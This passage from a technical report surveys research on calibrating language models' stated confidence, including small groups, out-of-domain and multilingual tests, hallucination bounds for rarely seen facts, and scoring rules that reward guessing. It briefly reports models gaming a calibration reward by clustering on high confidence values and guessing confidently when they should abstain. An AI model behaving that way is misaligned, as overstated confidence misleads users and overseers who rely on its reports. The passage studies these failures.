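Suppose a model states 0.9 for a group in which it is right half the time. This raises the penalty by 0.16 per question in that group, but if the group supplies 1% of the training questions, the average penalty rises by only 0.0016. An error of 4 percentage points across all groups would raise the average by the same amount. In general, an error of size e in a group of share π adds πe² to the average penalty. The patching algorithm in Section 5 uses the same weighting, which is why it can leave large errors in small groups.

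The best possible model would still state calibrated confidence for every group that it can recognise. However, training stops long before that point and all groups share the same parameters, so corrections with larger effects on the average reward tend to dominate. Sampling the group's questions twenty times as often would raise the reward lost to the error to about 0.03, but someone would first have to identify the group and collect enough graded questions from it. If a group is absent from the training questions, it does not affect the reward, and its calibration depends entirely on whether what the model learned elsewhere carries over.

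Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identified another obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before calibration training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only when the model states it, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is at most proportional to how often that happens. If a model states "50%" in one response per thousand, the training signal for that value is at most a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards.

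A model can then improve its average calibration by shifting between a few high confidence values, without learning which answers are doubtful. After training with the combined reward above, a Qwen model was right 39.1% less often on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues add a training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it states low confidence often enough for reinforcement learning to adjust it.

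### Tests outside the training domain

A test on a different kind of question shows how calibration training might affect a group that the training never included. Two other methods change what the model learns to predict:

- Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sample several answers, measure how much their meanings differ, and use Platt scaling to convert this into a probability of error. They then reward the model for stating that probability.
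- Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask for confidence twice. Before reasoning, the target is the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. After answering, it is whether that particular answer is right.

The table gives expected calibration errors in percentage points. GSM8K contains school maths problems, GPQA contains advanced science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain short factual questions. "Brier" means a reward that uses the Brier score.

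| Study and model | Training questions | Test questions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenane and colleagues, 7B, Brier | Trivia | GSM8K | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| Same model, answer variation | Trivia | GSM8K | 22.3 | 3.2 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Maths | GPQA | 41.9 | 9.3 |
| Same model | Maths | TriviaQA | 27.6 | 8.2 |
| Same model | Maths | SimpleQA | 72.0 | 29.6 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Maths | GPQA | 24.8 | 2.5 |
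| Same model | Maths | TriviaQA | 29.8 | 11.1 |
| Same model | Maths | SimpleQA | 88.7 | 39.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B, Brier | Maths | Eight general datasets | 46.9 | 31.2 |
| Same, with preparatory stage | Maths | Eight general datasets | 46.9 | 18.2 |

Calibration training usually transferred in part. Training with the Brier reward failed to calibrate confidence on GSM8K, but the stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as the method based on answer variation did, with an AUROC of 67% for both. The main problem was therefore that the stated values were too high or too low overall, which a small set of graded maths problems could correct. The low error of 3.2 points is encouraging but comes from one model and one test dataset.

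Of these tests, SimpleQA most resembles a group about which a model knows little, because both of Finlay and colleagues' models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly. Training removed more than half of the 30B model's error on SimpleQA, but the remaining 39.9 points imply an average stated confidence of 35–45%, at least seven times the accuracy.

Wang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning methods. On the general datasets, the methods' errors ranged from 24 to 48 points without the preparatory stage and from 17 to 19 with it. These are averages over whole datasets, so errors for a small group within a dataset could be much larger.

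### Confidence in different languages

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied languages absent from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by training it on example responses. They tuned three models on standard datasets, then tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, tuning raised confidence but not accuracy.

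The effect varied widely between models. On the 42-language benchmark, tuning on one dataset increased Gemma2-2B's average calibration error from 5 to 32 percentage points, but Mistral-7B's only from 4 to 5. On the second benchmark, Mistral's error fell slightly. Training with label smoothing reduced Gemma's error on the first benchmark to 4 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. This technique gives the correct token a training target of about 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over all tokens. It needed no examples in the affected languages.

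Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to the answer options, not the confidence that models stated. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) asked models to rate how difficult texts were to read and to state their confidence. Stated confidence averaged 76.8% for non-English texts and 80.7% for English ones. Grossman and Chen suggest that models may be underconfident in languages other than English.

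The evidence for this is weak. More than half of the non-English texts were excerpts from Greek textbooks, on which the ratings were least accurate. On single sentences in French, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, average confidence was 79–80%, close to the 81% for similar English sentences. In the best comparison, one model rated encyclopedia articles in English and French. The model correctly picked the easier of two articles in 94.7% of French pairs and 88.7% of English pairs, yet stated lower confidence in French. But with 150 pairs in each language, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the model stated its confidence in ratings of single articles, not in comparisons between two.

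The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They used different signals, tasks and models, and French is not a low-resource language. Neither compared dialects of one language or users from different demographic groups. A model that is well calibrated on standard English exam questions could still be overconfident on the same questions in a regional dialect, and the only way to find out is to grade its answers to them.

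### Facts seen once in training

Some groups are rare because little has been written about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that has learned only to imitate text will make up facts in such cases. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The model can serve as a classifier if we call a statement valid whenever the model would write it with probability above 1/E. Then

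rate of writing falsehoods ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − m,

where m measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes the statements it classifies as valid and how often they occur in the training distribution.

If the classifier accepts many false statements, the model must write falsehoods often, because it writes each accepted statement with probability above 1/E. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model writes them too rarely, with a total probability of at most V/E. A calibrated model must still give the rejected statements the right total probability, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

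If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates the chance that the next fact is new to the model. This is because a fact removed at random would be missing from the remaining data exactly when it had appeared only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has only learned to imitate text should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

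Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version. With high probability, for n training examples,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

With 364 false dates for each true one, the third term alone is 0.82, so this version gives no useful bound for birthdays. It works for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who did what, where and when. The corresponding term in the later bound, V/E, is only about 2/364 for birthdays, counting "I don't know" as a second valid response. Kalai and Vempala note that the argument doesn't imply that models must invent article titles, because few titles are likely to be missing from the training data.

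The argument assumes error-free training data, facts without any pattern, and a calibrated model. The first assumption makes the bound conservative, since errors in the data would probably add false statements. But we can conclude little from the theorem about a finished product that can look facts up or has learned to abstain. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, although it imitates its training text badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

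Calibration here is about how often the model writes each text, not the confidence it states. If a model guesses a birthday and adds "0.3% sure", the date is nearly always wrong, but the stated confidence is accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out honest stated confidence about rare facts.

For small groups, the share of facts seen only once can differ greatly from the average. It might be 5% for famous people and 60% for little-known ones. If the model is calibrated within each group, the minimum error rate would differ just as much. This fits the results in Section 8, where calibration was worst for people about whom little information was available.

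### How often models guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L).

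On SimpleQA, with penalties equivalent to L = 3 and L = 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% sure. Scores improved when the models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

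Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all SimpleQA questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

A model's guess rate is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions that it doesn't answer correctly. The same guess rate makes a larger share of the model's answers wrong in a group it knows less about. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about a common topic correctly and guesses on half of the rest. It then gives 20 wrong answers, so its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 25%. If it answers only 20 of 100 questions about a rare topic correctly, the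 same guess rate gives 40 wrong answers and a selective risk of 67%. Guess rates may also differ between topics, so an auditor needs to measure both the guess rate and the accuracy in each group.

### Turning stated confidence into a guarantee

Training with a proper scoring rule aims at honesty in the AI sense of Section 1, but it provides no statistical guarantee, because training may not find the statement that earns the highest reward. To make a claim about a group, a team still needs graded answers from that group that were kept out of training, and a bound that allows for sampling error.

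Stated confidence can still serve as the score in the methods from earlier sections. Split conformal prediction works with any score that the engineer fixes before calibration, even an overconfident one. For abstention, the engineer can use the group's own labels to set a threshold on stated confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 60% of the time, the threshold will reflect their actual error rate of 40%. The sample sizes from Section 7 also apply here.

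Stated confidence is a coarse score because it usually clusters on a few values. If 80% of a group's answers come with exactly 95% confidence, a threshold must accept all of them or none. If too many are wrong, the system may have to abstain on nearly the whole group. Adding token probability or agreement to the score can separate these answers, but the engineer has to decide how to combine the signals before calibration. The engineer also needs a rule for answers without a readable confidence, such as treating them as 0%. Leaving them out would limit the guarantee to answers that contain a number.

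A model can also state several answers, each with its own confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this with a version of the Brier reward. The paper contrasts the result with conformal prediction, because the model's lists don't guarantee coverage. When some of the source text needed to answer a question was removed, the model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time. As with the sampled answers in Section 8, changing the threshold can't fix such a list. If every unlisted answer gets the same lowest confidence, a set with 90% coverage must include all of them, so it is uninformative.
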